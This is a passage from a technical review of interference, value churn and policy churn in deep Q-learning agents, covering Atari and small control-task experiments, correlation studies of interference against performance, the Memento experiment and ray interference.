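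Measuring interference can still take more compute than training. The 2023 experiments trained on batches of 64, so evaluating all 1,000 stored transitions after every update would take about 16 times as many forward passes as the update itself. Researchers can save compute by measuring at a random subset of steps, because Iteration Interference is an average over steps. They can also evaluate fewer transitions, but this biases the result upwards, because the procedure keeps rises in error and sets falls to zero. If an update leaves the average error unchanged, a small sample will show a rise about half the time and a fall about half the time, so the measured interference will be above zero on average.

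Update Interference is in squared units of value, which also limits comparisons. Doubling every reward in a task, and every Q-value with it, would quadruple the figure without changing the agent's behaviour. An agent with inflated Q-values can score higher than one with accurate values, even if its updates disturb its estimates by the same percentage.

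## How far do values and greedy actions move after a single update?

*Churn* is the change in a network's outputs caused by an update. Measuring it takes only the outputs before and after the update, whereas measuring interference requires something to compare the estimates with, such as true values or targets. For a DQN, researchers measure how far the Q-values moved and in how many states the greedy action changed.

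### Value churn and policy churn

Tang and Berseth define churn for any network f. They take a *reference batch*, a set of inputs that does not overlap the training batch, and average the distance between old and new outputs over it:

churn = average of d(f′(x), f(x)) over the inputs x in the reference batch

Here f and f′ are the network before and after the update, and d is a measure of distance. *Value churn* applies this to a Q-network. At a single state-action pair y, it is the signed change

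c(y) = Q′(y) − Q(y)

Over a batch, it is the average of |c(y)|, so that rises and falls do not cancel.

*Policy churn* is the corresponding change in the agent's choices. Some algorithms train a separate policy network, and for these Tang and Berseth use the change in that network's output, π′(s) − π(s). A DQN has no policy network, so they count the reference states in which the greedy action changed. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, arrive at the same count from a formula that also covers policies with random choices:

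W(s) = ½ × Σ |π′(a | s) − π(a | s)|, where the sum runs over the actions

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. A greedy policy assigns probability 1 to one action, so W(s) is 1 if the greedy action changed and 0 otherwise. The average of W over many states is the share of those states whose greedy action changed.

Tang and Berseth leave the training batch out of the measurement because the update should change the estimates for that batch. In their experiments, they draw two random batches independently from the replay buffer, and these batches rarely overlap.

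### The same churn can help or harm

In the three-pair example, B and C are two actions in the same state. The update for A raises Q(B) from 2.3 to 2.7 and leaves Q(C) at 2.5. With B and C as the reference batch, value churn is (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2. The greedy action changes from C to B in the only reference state, so policy churn is 100 per cent. In the next table, B's target varies and C's stays at 2.5.

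| B's target | Squared error at B, before and after | Value churn | Change in greedy action | Action with the higher target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.36, 1.00 | 0.2 | C to B | C |
| 2.5 | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.2 | C to B | tie |
| 3.5 | 1.44, 0.64 | 0.2 | C to B | B |

With a target of 1.7, the update made Q(B) less accurate and switched the agent from the right action to the wrong one. With a target of 3.5, it made Q(B) more accurate and corrected the agent's choice. With a target of 2.5, where the two actions are equally good, Q(B) went from 0.2 too low to 0.2 too high. Churn is the same in all three cases because it is calculated without the targets.

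Value churn and policy churn can also disagree with each other. The greedy action changes only if the update closes the *action gap*, the difference between the two highest Q-values in a state. By the kernel formula, an update for A changes the gap between C and B by about

αδ × [k(C, A) − k(B, A)] = 0.5 × 1.0 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.4

The two estimates were only 0.2 apart, so the update reversed the order of the actions. If it had raised both estimates by 0.4, value churn would have been twice as large and policy churn would have been zero.

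When γ is close to 1, the gap between the values of the best action and a worse one is often small. If the worse action only delays the agent by one step, its true value is γ times that of the best action. With γ = 0.99, the gap is 1 per cent of the best action's value, so a slight change in either estimate can reverse their order.

### Measuring policy churn on Atari

Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind measured policy churn in two agents on 15 Atari games, with three runs per game. The first was DoubleDQN, a DQN that builds its targets by double Q-learning. It had 1.7 million weights and trained with RMSProp on batches of 32 transitions. The second was a variant of R2D2, whose recurrent network carries memory from one step to the next. It had 5.5 million weights and trained with Adam on batches of 32 sequences of 80 steps, gathered by 192 parallel copies of the agent.

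One update after each refresh, the target network is exactly one update older than the current network. At those moments, the researchers compared the two networks' greedy actions on batches of states from the replay buffer.

On average, a single update changed the greedy action in about 9 per cent of states for DoubleDQN and 6 per cent for R2D2. Schaul and colleagues round this to 10 per cent for a typical DQN run. Since DQN makes about ten million updates, its greedy action in an average state changes about a million times during training.

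In a survey, more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, estimated how many updates it takes for the greedy action to change in 10 per cent of states. Their median answer was 1,000, with a range from one to a million.

Other kinds of learning show far less change. Value iteration, an exact planning method for small tabular problems, changed the greedy action an average of 0.57 times per state while solving a 16-by-16 gridworld. A network learning to recognise handwritten digits changed its label for the average image about ten times over 1,000 to 10,000 updates.

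In R2D2, the share of states whose greedy action differed between two networks rose quickly with the number of updates separating them, then levelled off, usually between 20 and 60 per cent. A policy from 100 updates earlier generally differed from the current one only slightly more than a policy from 20 updates earlier. Schaul and colleagues consider this consistent with churn that affects only some states, where the greedy action keeps switching back and forth.

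Churn also continued after the agents had stopped improving. In Pong, where the final policy was arguably optimal, about 5 per cent of greedy actions still changed at each update. An agent whose actions keep changing can still play well because many policies are equally good. In a game where the player falls, for example, the choice of direction may have no effect until the player lands. In Catch, a small game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball, the greedy action late in training changed mostly in states where the ball was still high and the exact action mattered little.

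Low churn does not guarantee good learning. In the game Freeway, one DoubleDQN run learned to play well and the other two collapsed to a score of zero. The two failed runs had much lower churn than the successful one.

### What makes the greedy action so unstable?

To find the cause, Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames and then changed one part of the training at a time, in five games:

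- **Fixed data.** They continued training on experience from a frozen copy of the policy, so the data no longer shifted with the agent's behaviour. Churn stayed high.
- **Fixed targets.** They also replaced the bootstrapped targets with the rewards that the frozen policy actually went on to collect. Churn stayed at a similar level.
- **Frozen layers.** They froze all but the last layer of the network, which left a linear learner on top of fixed features. Churn fell dramatically. It rose again when they allowed more layers to train.

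Policy churn is therefore not mainly caused by shifting data and moving targets, the usual explanations for interference in reinforcement learning. The result with frozen layers fits the kernel formula, because when only the output weights train, an update for one action cannot change the value estimates for other actions.

Redundant actions did not explain churn, since most switches were between actions with different effects. Giving the agent all 18 joystick actions in every Atari game, even games that use only a few of them, barely affected churn.

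The action gap did affect churn. *Advantage Learning*, a variant of Q-learning that lowers the values of all but the best action, widened the gaps and substantially reduced churn. DoubleDQN, which uses Double Q-learning, churned only slightly less than plain DQN.

Schaul and colleagues conclude that high churn probably needs both a deep network, in which every update can affect all states and actions, and a noisy learning process, such as one with small batches or a large learning rate. The digit classifier had a deep network but little churn. In preliminary tests, churn was also high outside Atari (about 20 per cent per update on a set of 3D environments) and in an agent with a separate policy network.

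### The case that churn helps exploration

A greedy agent in a nearly deterministic game would see almost the same episode again and again if its policy stayed fixed. Schaul and colleagues argue that churn provides much of the variety usually credited to occasional random actions, and they tested this by training DoubleDQN on Atari in four ways:

| Network that chooses actions | Random actions after the opening phase | Result |
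|---|---|---|
| Current network | 1 per cent | Normal performance |
| Current network | None | Good performance in many games |
| Target network, refreshed every 7,500 updates | 1 per cent | Sometimes worse |
| Target network, refreshed every 7,500 updates | None | Collapse in most games |

All four versions took many random actions during the first 2 per cent of training. After that, random actions were often unnecessary as long as the agent followed the current network, whose greedy actions kept changing.

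According to Schaul and colleagues, churn also explores differently from random actions. The greedy policy often undoes a random action at the next step, whereas a changed network can follow a different plan for several steps. Churn probably favours actions whose estimated values are close to the best. This would help in games where a random move can be fatal, but it could leave an agent stuck when only an apparently bad action leads anywhere new.

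Their experiments suggest that exploration through churn needs only a small part of that churn. Most of the benefit remained when they used a third copy of the network only to choose actions and refreshed it about every 1,000 updates. Without random actions, Advantage Learning scored higher than double Q-learning despite its lower churn. R2D2 coped less well without random actions, and its exploration appeared to suffer in half the games. It had no opening phase of random play and made only 40,000 updates.

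The four-way comparison changed which network acted but kept the learning rule the same. It therefore shows that varied behaviour is useful, but not whether moving the estimates themselves helps.

### The chain effect

Tang and Berseth argue that churn can harm learning because each update starts from estimates that the last one disturbed. They call this the *chain effect*. In a value-based method, it works as follows:

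1. An update for one batch causes value churn at pairs outside it.
2. In some states, this changes the greedy action.
3. The next batch contains pairs whose own estimates have moved, or whose targets depend on estimates that have moved. Their TD errors and gradients are therefore different, and so is the next update.
4. That update causes more churn, and the cycle repeats.

Tang and Berseth derive the change in the next update for algorithms with a separate policy network. The equivalent for Q-learning without a target network is

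disturbed δ = original δ + γ × [c(s′, a′) + g] − c(s, a)

The original δ is the TD error that the pair (s, a) would have had without churn, a′ is the old greedy action at the next state s′, and g is the new estimate for the new greedy action minus the new estimate for a′. If the greedy action has not changed, g is zero. Otherwise g is positive, because the new greedy action has the highest new estimate. Switching the greedy action therefore always raises this target, although the churn at a′ may lower it.

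Suppose a fourth state-action pair, E, gives no reward and leads to the state that B and C share. With γ = 0.9, E's target is 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 before the update for A. The update makes B the greedy action, with an estimate of 2.7, which raises E's target to 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43. C's estimate has not changed, so the whole rise of 0.18 comes from the greedy action switching from C to B. If B's target is 1.7, the rise is an error, and training on E will carry part of it into Q(E) and into other estimates that overlap with E's.

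A target network would keep E's target at 2.25 until the next refresh. With double Q-learning, E's target would immediately fall to 0.9 × 2.3 = 2.07, because the current network would choose B and the target network would value B at 2.3.

Tang and Berseth call these effects a bias, but they compare against a hypothetical network in which an update moves only the estimates in its own batch, so even helpful generalisation counts as bias. If B's target is 3.5, the correct target for E is 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15, so the rise from 2.25 to 2.43 is an improvement. The same chain can spread helpful generalisation as well as interference. The derivation shows how churn reaches the next update, but not which effect dominates over a whole run, and Tang and Berseth leave that analysis to future work. They also suspect that changes in greedy actions harm value-based methods, and present this as a hypothesis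 to test.

Their measurements used DoubleDQN on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. Every 1,000 updates, they compared the current network with its versions from each of the previous 20 updates, then averaged the results over training and six runs. Value churn grew with the number of updates between versions, and the share of states with a different greedy action rose above 20 per cent. That share covers gaps of up to 20 updates, so it is not directly comparable with the 9 per cent that Schaul and colleagues found after one. The highest Q-value in a state tended to fall over the same span, so other changes usually outweighed the upward effect of switching greedy actions.

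These measurements show that churn accumulates. The main evidence that it affects performance is that reducing it raised scores in most of the settings Tang and Berseth tried.

*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a complete example of the harmful cycle. The agent used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which trains a policy network alongside a network that estimates the value of each state. In a four-room gridworld, the value network overestimated rarely visited states in the bottom room and along the leftmost wall, and the policy there got worse. The policy then changed to avoid those areas, so the agent never collected the data that would have corrected the estimates, and catastrophic forgetting occurred around iteration 80. In this environment, churn reduced exploration, the opposite of what Schaul and colleagues found on Atari.

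### Larger agents and other losses

In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) measured policy churn, or how often a single update changes the greedy action, in a much stronger Atari agent that combined six improvements with an earlier extension of DQN. They trained the agent for 200 million frames on the game Phoenix, with and without each component. The table shows averages over three runs.

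| Version of the agent | Policy churn | Average action gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.8% | 0.282 | 330,000 |
| Without the Munchausen term | 11.0% | 0.055 | 184,000 |
| Without the quantile loss | 0.5% | 0.180 | 187,000 |
| Without the Impala network | 4.5% | 0.215 | 21,000 |
| Without the max-pooling layer | 4.2% | 0.264 | 406,000 |

The *Munchausen term* adds to each target a quantity based on the policy's probability of choosing the action taken. Removing it shrank the action gap and nearly tripled churn, which fits the earlier finding on gaps. The *quantile loss* trains the network to predict the whole distribution of future reward, whereas DQN predicts only the average. Removing it also shrank the gap, but churn almost disappeared. The choice of loss can therefore affect churn through something other than the action gap.

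The score did not improve with either more or less churn. It fell by almost half both when churn tripled and when churn nearly vanished. Replacing the Impala network, which is deeper than DQN's, eliminated most of the performance but hardly changed churn. Clark and colleagues suggest that the complete agent has a harmless level of churn that may help exploration. The table is not enough to test this, because the data come from a single game at the end of training and each component affects more than churn.

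The complete agent made only 781,000 updates, because it trained on large batches from 64 parallel games. If 3.8 per cent of greedy actions had changed at every update, the average state would have changed its greedy action about 30,000 times, compared with a million for DQN. After each round of updates, the algorithm in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) measures a related quantity, how far the agent's behaviour has moved on a reference batch, and uses it to adjust the amount of data collected for the next round. The reference batch comes from data the agent has just trained on, so the measure includes intended changes as well as churn.

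Larger networks may churn more. When Tang and Berseth made PPO's networks up to 16 times wider or deeper, policy churn increased and performance fell. PPO limits how far an update can move the policy on states in the training batch, but churn can move the policy past that limit on other states without the algorithm detecting it.

Churn can also grow over long training. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that, in agents learning a sequence of tasks, churn increased as the kernel matrix lost *rank*, the number of independent ways in which an update can move the estimates. A table has full rank because each estimate can move alone. At rank one, all gradients lie along one line, and an update for any pair moves every other estimate in a fixed proportion, unless that estimate's gradient is zero.

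A network close to that extreme churns heavily and has trouble fitting new targets, because it can no longer adjust its estimates separately. The loss of rank therefore links churn with plasticity loss. Churn may also contribute to the loss of rank, since Tang and colleagues found that reducing churn helped preserve the rank.

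## Does higher measured interference go with worse performance?

Two studies of small control tasks, both by the Alberta group that designed the measures, found that agents with more interference tended to be less stable and to score lower. Both studies compared agents that differed in several settings at once, so those settings, rather than interference, could have lowered the scores.

### Measuring lost performance

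For their 2023 study, Liu and colleagues needed a separate measure of how much skill an agent loses during training, which they called *performance degradation*. At the end of each iteration of Deep Q-iteration, the agent adopts a new greedy policy. The researchers ran that policy for 50 episodes, with a random first action in each, and took the average return, written J(π) here. The degradation at iteration k is the best earlier result minus the new one:

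Iteration Degradation(k) = max(J(π₁), …, J(πₖ)) − J(πₖ₊₁)

If successive policies score 100, 300, 200, 400 and 150, the drop to 200 gives a degradation of 100 and the drop to 150 gives 250. A new best score gives a negative value. The summary for a run is the mean of the largest 10 per cent of these values, as it was for interference.

Liu and colleagues considered measuring interference by drops in performance but rejected the idea, because damage to the value estimates may not affect the agent's behaviour until later, if at all. An agent may also give up reward for a while to explore, which lowers its score even though no estimate has got worse. Measuring interference separately from performance also makes the correlation between them informative, since interference defined as a falling score would go with worse performance by definition.

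Under this formula, if an agent collapses at iteration 150 and never recovers, every later iteration shows a large degradation, although the harmful updates may have ended long before. Sampling noise also inflates the measured degradation, because the best of several hundred noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose a policy never changes and its episode returns have a standard deviation of 10. An average over 50 episodes then has a standard error of about 1.4, and after a few hundred evaluations the measured degradation would be about 6 or 7.

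### The 2023 study

Liu and colleagues chose two classic tasks, Cartpole and Acrobot. Earlier work had found catastrophic forgetting in Cartpole, where the agent earns a reward for every step it keeps a pole balanced. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing a jointed arm up from rest and receives a penalty for every step until it succeeds. A Cartpole agent begins each episode in a good position, whereas an Acrobot agent must explore to find the goal.

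They varied three settings:

- the replay buffer held 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 transitions;
- an iteration lasted 100, 200 or 400 steps;
- each of the two hidden layers had 64, 128, 256 or 512 units.

That makes 36 combinations. The researchers ran each one ten times with target networks and ten times without, for 360 agents of each kind. Every agent trained for 400 iterations (between 40,000 and 160,000 steps) with the Adam optimiser and the same learning rate. The researchers calculated interference and degradation over the last 200 iterations and plotted one against the other, with one point per run.

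They report a strong correlation between interference and degradation among the agents with target networks. Their scatter plots cover the 200-step iterations, and they say the other two lengths gave qualitatively similar results. They capped the plotted interference at 1 to keep every point in view, so the plots do not show how degradation varies among agents with the most interference.

Without target networks, most agents were unstable and many had the maximum possible degradation. Liu and colleagues consider interference uninformative for agents that have not learned well, since an update may have no knowledge to damage. But severe interference could be the reason an agent never learned, and their measure alone cannot identify that cause. They suspected this had happened in Acrobot, where a training method designed to reduce interference made failing agents perform reasonably well.

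They addressed part of this problem by first training agents offline with *Implicit Q-learning*, a method for learning from a fixed dataset. In that dataset, 4 per cent of the transitions came from a near-optimal policy and the rest came from random behaviour. After 70,000 offline updates, each agent continued learning by interacting with the environment for 400 iterations of 200 updates. This experiment added two tasks, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, with ten runs in each environment.

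The researchers measured interference and degradation separately for every 50 iterations of this online phase and again found a correlation. A few points had far more interference than the rest, so the main plot shows a narrower range. Each run supplied several points, which are not independent. If updates tend to become less disruptive and scores steadier as training settles, interference and degradation will both fall over time, which alone would produce some correlation.

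### The 2020 study

The earlier study, by Liu and colleagues, used ordinary DQN agents and a different measure, expected interference, which is the fall in the true value of the greedy policy after one update. They summarised it by its largest 10 per cent (expected tail interference) and its spread (Interference Dispersion). They trained agents for 20,000 steps in Cart-pole and 90,000 in the Two-Room gridworld, with 135 combinations of buffer size, batch size, layer width and target-network refresh interval.

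They compared interference with four measures of performance:

- *Average episodic return* is the mean return over the second half of training.
- *Stable average return* mixes that figure with the mean of the worst 10 per cent of returns.
- *Consecutive stable performance* is the longest unbroken stretch above a threshold, as a share of all training steps.
- *Sample efficiency* is higher the sooner the agent stays above the threshold for 500 steps in a row.

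They compared the rankings using *Kendall's rank correlation*, which checks whether two measures put each pair of agents in the same order. The coefficient is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1. A value of −0.4 would mean that the agent with more interference performed worse in 70 per cent of pairs and better in 30 per cent. Because the coefficient uses only the order, a few agents with very high interference cannot dominate it.

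Both summaries of interference were negatively correlated with all four performance measures in Cart-pole. Expected tail interference was also negatively correlated with them in the Two-Room gridworld, where Interference Dispersion was too close to zero to be useful.

Part of this result follows from the definition, because expected interference is itself a loss of performance. If researchers compute it from the same starting states as the return, its sum over a stretch of training is the total fall in return over that stretch. An agent with high tail interference has therefore had sharp drops in policy quality and will rarely have a long stable stretch. More independent evidence comes from the version that replaces true values with squared TD errors on stored transitions. Its correlations with performance were a little weaker but still negative.

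In the Two-Room gridworld, agents without target networks did not fit the pattern because they had both high interference and high average returns. Liu and colleagues attribute this to when performance was measured. Target networks slowed learning, so agents that used them were still improving when scoring began, halfway through the long stay in room two. Agents without them learned faster but oscillated. Liu and colleagues expected a longer run to show a clearer trend, but they did not carry one out. Because scoring covered this period, the correlations also leave out the agent's return to room one, where its loss of skill was most visible.

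### Which settings changed the amount of interference?

The two studies disagree about what raises interference:

| | 2020 study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | DQN | Deep Q-iteration |
| Interference measured by | Fall in the greedy policy's true value | Rise in squared TD error |
| Effect of a target network in Cart-pole | More interference | Less interference |
| Effect of a target network elsewhere | Less interference (Two-Room) | Less interference (Acrobot) |
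| Effect of wider layers | Little effect (128 to 512 units) | More interference (64 to 512 units) |
| Effect of a larger replay buffer | Little effect (100 to 2,000 transitions) | None reported (1,000 to 10,000 transitions) |

In Liu and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the refresh interval of the target network mattered far more than batch size, buffer size or width. They concluded that the target network did harm in Cart-pole because the task did not need one. In 2023 they found the opposite in the same task and regarded it as expected, but did not explain the reversal.

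One possible explanation is that the studies measured different things. The 2023 measure keeps the targets fixed for agents with a target network but lets them move with the weights for agents without one. If an update raises every estimate by 1, every TD error changes by 1 when the targets are fixed, but by only 0.01 when they move and γ is 0.99. The interference figures for the two kinds of agent are therefore not on quite the same scale. The studies also differed in training length, buffer size and whether the policy stayed fixed between refreshes, any of which could have contributed.

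The finding on width has a similar complication. In the Atari experiments by van Hasselt and colleagues, larger networks were more prone to inflated Q-values under plain Q-learning. Inflated values raise squared TD errors, so a wider network could have higher measured interference even if its updates don't disturb its estimates by a larger percentage.

The 2020 experiment that updated a Cart-pole network's hidden and output layers separately allows a more detailed comparison. It also included a network trained to have sparse features. The table shows expected tail interference, averaged over ten runs.

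| Version of the agent | Output layer, from rollouts | Hidden layers, from rollouts | Output layer, from TD errors | Hidden layers, from TD errors | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.2 | 5.1 | 1.02 | 0.22 | 84.5 |
| Lower learning rate for the output layer | 14.1 | 3.8 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 86.9 |
| Sparse features | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 89.5 |

In the standard agent, the gap between the layers also appears when interference is calculated from TD errors. Performance rose as interference from the output layer fell, as the correlation predicts, but the evidence comes from three versions of one agent in one task. Lowering a learning rate or making the features sparse also changes how the network learns in other ways.

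Schaul and colleagues found that policy churn in Atari agents fell sharply when they froze the earlier layers and trained only the last one. The Cart-pole result is compatible with this finding, despite the apparent conflict, because the Cart-pole agent kept updating its hidden layers between updates to the output layer. Its output weights therefore had to adjust to features that were still changing.

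### Does interference cause the loss of performance?

A correlation across settings can appear even if interference has no effect on performance. Suppose narrow networks have an interference of about 0.1 and a degradation of about 10, while wide networks have about 0.5 and 50. The pooled agents would show a strong correlation, even if interference did not predict which of two equally wide networks would degrade more. The 2023 study has ten runs of every combination, so its data could show whether the correlation holds among identically configured agents, but Liu and colleagues report only the pooled plots.

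The correlation also reversed for network size in van Hasselt and colleagues' experiments. Inflated estimates generally went with lower scores, but larger networks had more inflated estimates and still played better. A measure that predicts poor performance across a collection of agents can therefore still mislead a researcher choosing between two network sizes.

Differences in competence could also produce a correlation. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, a Cart-pole policy that always balances for 20 steps has a value of about 18, and one that balances for 500 steps has a value of about 99. If an update disturbs all estimates by the same percentage, the squared changes are about 30 times as large for the better agent. That agent can also lose much more return. An agent that never learned to balance would therefore tend to have low interference and low degradation, while one that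 learned and then got worse would have high levels of both.

A worse policy might also degrade the value estimates. It takes the agent into unfamiliar states, where transitions have large TD errors and so cause larger updates. Deep Q-iteration prevents this within an iteration by holding the policy fixed, but a bad policy can still affect the data in the next iteration.

The order of events would help to separate these explanations, but the 2023 summary does not preserve it. The 20 iterations with the most interference need not be the 20 with the most degradation, or even come before them. If interference causes the drops in performance, a rise in interference should predict a fall in the score soon afterwards within the same run. The fine-tuning experiment comes closer to this test by measuring each stretch of 50 iterations separately, but it still pools different runs and does not compare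 one stretch with the next.

The papers acknowledge several of these limits. The 2023 paper says that its experiments did not carefully control for exploration or the distribution of data in the buffer, and that the scatter in its plots points to causes of degradation other than interference. The 2020 paper calls for tests on more environments and agents, and for a clearer theoretical account of why changes in TD error work so well as a substitute for true interference.

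They also considered the extension from Deep Q-iteration to DQN unfinished. In Deep Q-iteration, an update that damages an estimate does not affect behaviour if later updates repair the estimate before the iteration ends. In DQN, even brief damage can change what the agent does and which data it collects. The link between interference and performance could therefore be stronger in DQN, although brief changes in behaviour might also help the agent explore. The 2020 study did use DQN, but its main measure is circular, as described above.

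### Larger tests

No direct replication of either correlation study seems to have appeared by late 2026. The largest related experiment is by Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), also from the Alberta group, in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They measured six properties of a network's hidden features, including interference, to find out which ones help it learn a new task.

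They trained DQN agents to reach a goal in a small maze from an image of the grid. They then froze the hidden features and trained a new value network on top of them to reach a different goal. They tested 150 sets of features on 173 goal positions, for 25,950 combinations. The sets differed in the type of hidden unit, the number of features and the *auxiliary task*, an extra prediction problem the network learned alongside the main one.

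Wang and colleagues measured interference by comparing squared TD errors on 1,000 transitions before and after each block of 64 updates, the interval between target network refreshes. They took the top 10 per cent of these changes and rescaled the result so that a higher score meant less interference.

The best features made the value function simple to learn and had moderate overlap between states and moderate sparsity, but low interference did not distinguish them. Features at the extremes of any property were never the best. One auxiliary task, in which the network learned to reach five imaginary goals, improved transfer for networks with ordinary ReLU units and worsened it for networks with a sparser kind of unit. Measured interference did not change in either case, even though performance changed a good deal.

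This result is compatible with the earlier correlations because the studies measured different outcomes. Wang and colleagues measured how fast a new value network learned from frozen features, whereas the 2023 study measured how much performance an agent lost while training on one task. Wang and colleagues also recorded interference during the original training, not during the transfer, when it might have affected the scores directly. Comparing errors only every 64 updates misses any damage that later updates in the same block repair. The nearly 26,000 combinations also came from only 150 sets of features in one maze.

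They had the same problem with weak agents as Liu and colleagues. Their initial results were inconsistent because they had trained the agents poorly, and the patterns became clear only after they tuned the agents to perform reasonably well.

The relationship may also be nonlinear. Sanati and colleagues varied the momentum and number of parameters of networks learning a regression task, and compared forgetting with how quickly the training loss fell. Networks that forgot a moderate amount learned fastest. Too little forgetting slowed adaptation to new data, and too much made learning unstable. These results do not settle the question for Q-learning, because the study used supervised learning on fixed data and its forgetting score also counts the loss of incorrect predictions. But if interference follows a similar pattern, a single correlation coefficient would be misleading, because less interference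 would go with better performance among agents with a lot of it but could go with worse performance among agents with very little.

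## Does learning one part of an Atari game damage estimates in another?

The correlation studies compared agents whose settings already differed, but Fedus and colleagues (2020) intervened in the learning itself. They gave the late part of a game its own network, so that learning there could not change the estimates for the early part, and the score rose in most Atari games. They also measured how training on one part of a game changes the TD errors in other parts.

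### The Memento experiment

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player crosses a long series of dangerous rooms and rarely scores. Fedus and colleagues trained Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN, with an added bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. Its score levelled off at 6,600. They then copied the network and trained the copy separately, starting from the game state where the first agent had stopped making progress. The copy reached scores of up to 14,500. They named this the *Memento observation* and concluded that a single network could not learn to play past that point without degrading the policy that got it there.

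Fedus and colleagues repeated the experiment on the whole Atari suite. The copy beat the original agent in 75.0 per cent of games with Rainbow and 73.8 per cent with DQN. Together, the original and the copy have twice as many weights as one agent and have trained for longer, so they also tested a single Rainbow agent with each of these advantages separately.

| Change to the original agent | Median gain in score |
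|---|---|
| Rainbow, separate copy from one late state | 25.0% |
| DQN, separate copy from one late state | 17.0% |
| Rainbow, separate copy from several late states | 11.9% |
| Rainbow, one network trained for 400 million frames, not 200 million | 3.3% |
| Rainbow, one network with twice the capacity | 7.4% |

The 7.4 per cent comes from the paper's main text, but a caption in its appendix reports no median gain from doubling the capacity. Both figures are far below 25.0 per cent. In Montezuma's Revenge, neither longer training nor a wider network reliably raised the plateau, whether the agent used one-, three- or ten-step targets. Each control changed only one thing, so they do not show what a larger network would achieve with longer training.

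A single start state can be a bad choice, for example if the character is already trapped. Starting the copy from several states avoided this problem and raised scores in more games, but the median gain fell because the copy had to handle more varied situations. The type of game also mattered. In Private Eye, which has a countdown timer, a copy that started late scored slightly less than the original.

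### Errors at one score level after training on another

An Atari game has no labelled stages, so Fedus and colleagues divided play into segments by score. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, transitions before the first reward form one segment, and those between the first and second rewards form the next. They held the target network fixed, trained the Q-network on transitions from one segment only, and recorded the change in TD error on every segment. Repeating this for each segment gives a matrix of the changes for every pair of training and test segments.

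The three-pair example shows how to read one. The table treats each of A, B and C as a segment containing one pair and gives the change in squared TD error after one update with a step size of 0.5.

| Trained on | Change at A | Change at B | Change at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.75 | +0.64 | 0 |
| B | +0.54 | −0.27 | +0.03 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal entries show progress on the segment that supplied the training data, and the other entries show effects on the other segments. Training on A damages B and training on B damages A, so an agent that alternated between them would keep losing part of what it had learned. Update Interference, which Liu and colleagues proposed later, would average each row into a single number and hide this pattern.

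Training on one segment usually reduced errors on other segments in Pong and Qbert, but often increased them in Montezuma's Revenge and Breakout. Pong looks and works the same at every score, so learning to return the ball early in a match also helps later. In Montezuma's Revenge, a higher score means different rooms with different hazards. The copies in the Memento experiment gained little in Pong and Qbert, as one would expect if the gains in other games came from removing interference.

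The matrix shows what happens when training uses only one segment. A replay buffer normally mixes segments, so updates on B could repair the damage that updates on A cause to estimates in B. Whether the damage lasts depends on the data sampled from the buffer.

### Replay follows the agent through the game

Fedus and colleagues recorded how often Rainbow sampled transitions from each of the first five segments of Montezuma's Revenge. Early in training, nearly every sample came from the first segment because the agent had not discovered the others. The batches then contained all five segments for a while, but later came almost entirely from the last one. After longer training, the sampling shifted back and forth between segments.

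The network therefore trained on experience in something like the blocks that McCloskey and Cohen used for their sums, even though the replay buffer was meant to shuffle it. Rainbow's *prioritised replay* contributes to this, because it samples transitions with large TD errors more often. Errors are largest in the part of the game the agent has just reached, so replay samples that segment at the expense of the others. If the estimates for the old segments then deteriorate, their errors grow and replay samples them more often again, which would produce the oscillation.

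Sampling uniformly may not solve the problem, because an agent may spend a long time at the edge of what it has learned and fill the buffer with transitions from that one place. The segments also cannot be learned independently, as separate tasks can. The agent has to play through the early segments to reach the later ones, and each segment's targets depend on estimates from the next.

### Ray interference

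Schaul, Borsa and colleagues had predicted learning in stages a year earlier, in *Ray Interference* (2019). They argue that when an objective is a sum of parts, such as the rooms of a game, learning stalls on plateaus if both improving one part makes another worse and the agent learns more about a part the better it already performs there.

Their smallest example has two situations with two actions each. The agent receives a reward of 1 for the matching action and 0 for the other. J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities that it acts correctly in the first and second situations. One shared weight shifts the agent towards the same action in both, so raising it helps in one situation and hurts in the other. The cosine between the gradients of J₁ and J₂ is −½ everywhere.

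The agent learns only from actions it has tried and been rewarded for. The gradient for each situation is therefore proportional to u = J(1 − J), which vanishes when the agent always succeeds but also when it always fails. For very small steps, the two probabilities change at the rates

rate for J₁ = 2u₁² − u₁u₂

rate for J₂ = 2u₂² − u₁u₂

Suppose the agent starts with J₁ = 0.05 and J₂ = 0.3. Then u₁ is 0.0475 and u₂ is 0.21, so J₂ rises at a rate of 0.078 while J₁ falls at 0.005. Schaul and colleagues call this a *winner-take-all* region, because the stronger skill improves while making the weaker one worse. The stronger skill stops interfering once J₂ is close to 1, but by then the agent hardly ever acts correctly in the other situation and has almost nothing to learn from. At J₁ = 0.01 and J₂ = 0.99, the total improves at a rate of 0.0002, compared with 0.125 when both are 0.5. The learning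 curve stays nearly flat for a long time before rising again.

With eight situations and eight actions, most learning curves looked like staircases, and each plateau took exponentially longer to escape than the one before. The effect disappeared when separate networks or a table removed the conflict between situations. It also disappeared when uniformly random actions, or training on the correct answers, removed the link between performance and learning.

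Schaul and colleagues suggested that interference might cause learning plateaus in Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, learning to eat pellets, avoid ghosts and eat ghosts could interfere with one another. Fedus and colleagues regard their results as confirming this hypothesis for Montezuma's Revenge and showing that the problem is more widespread.

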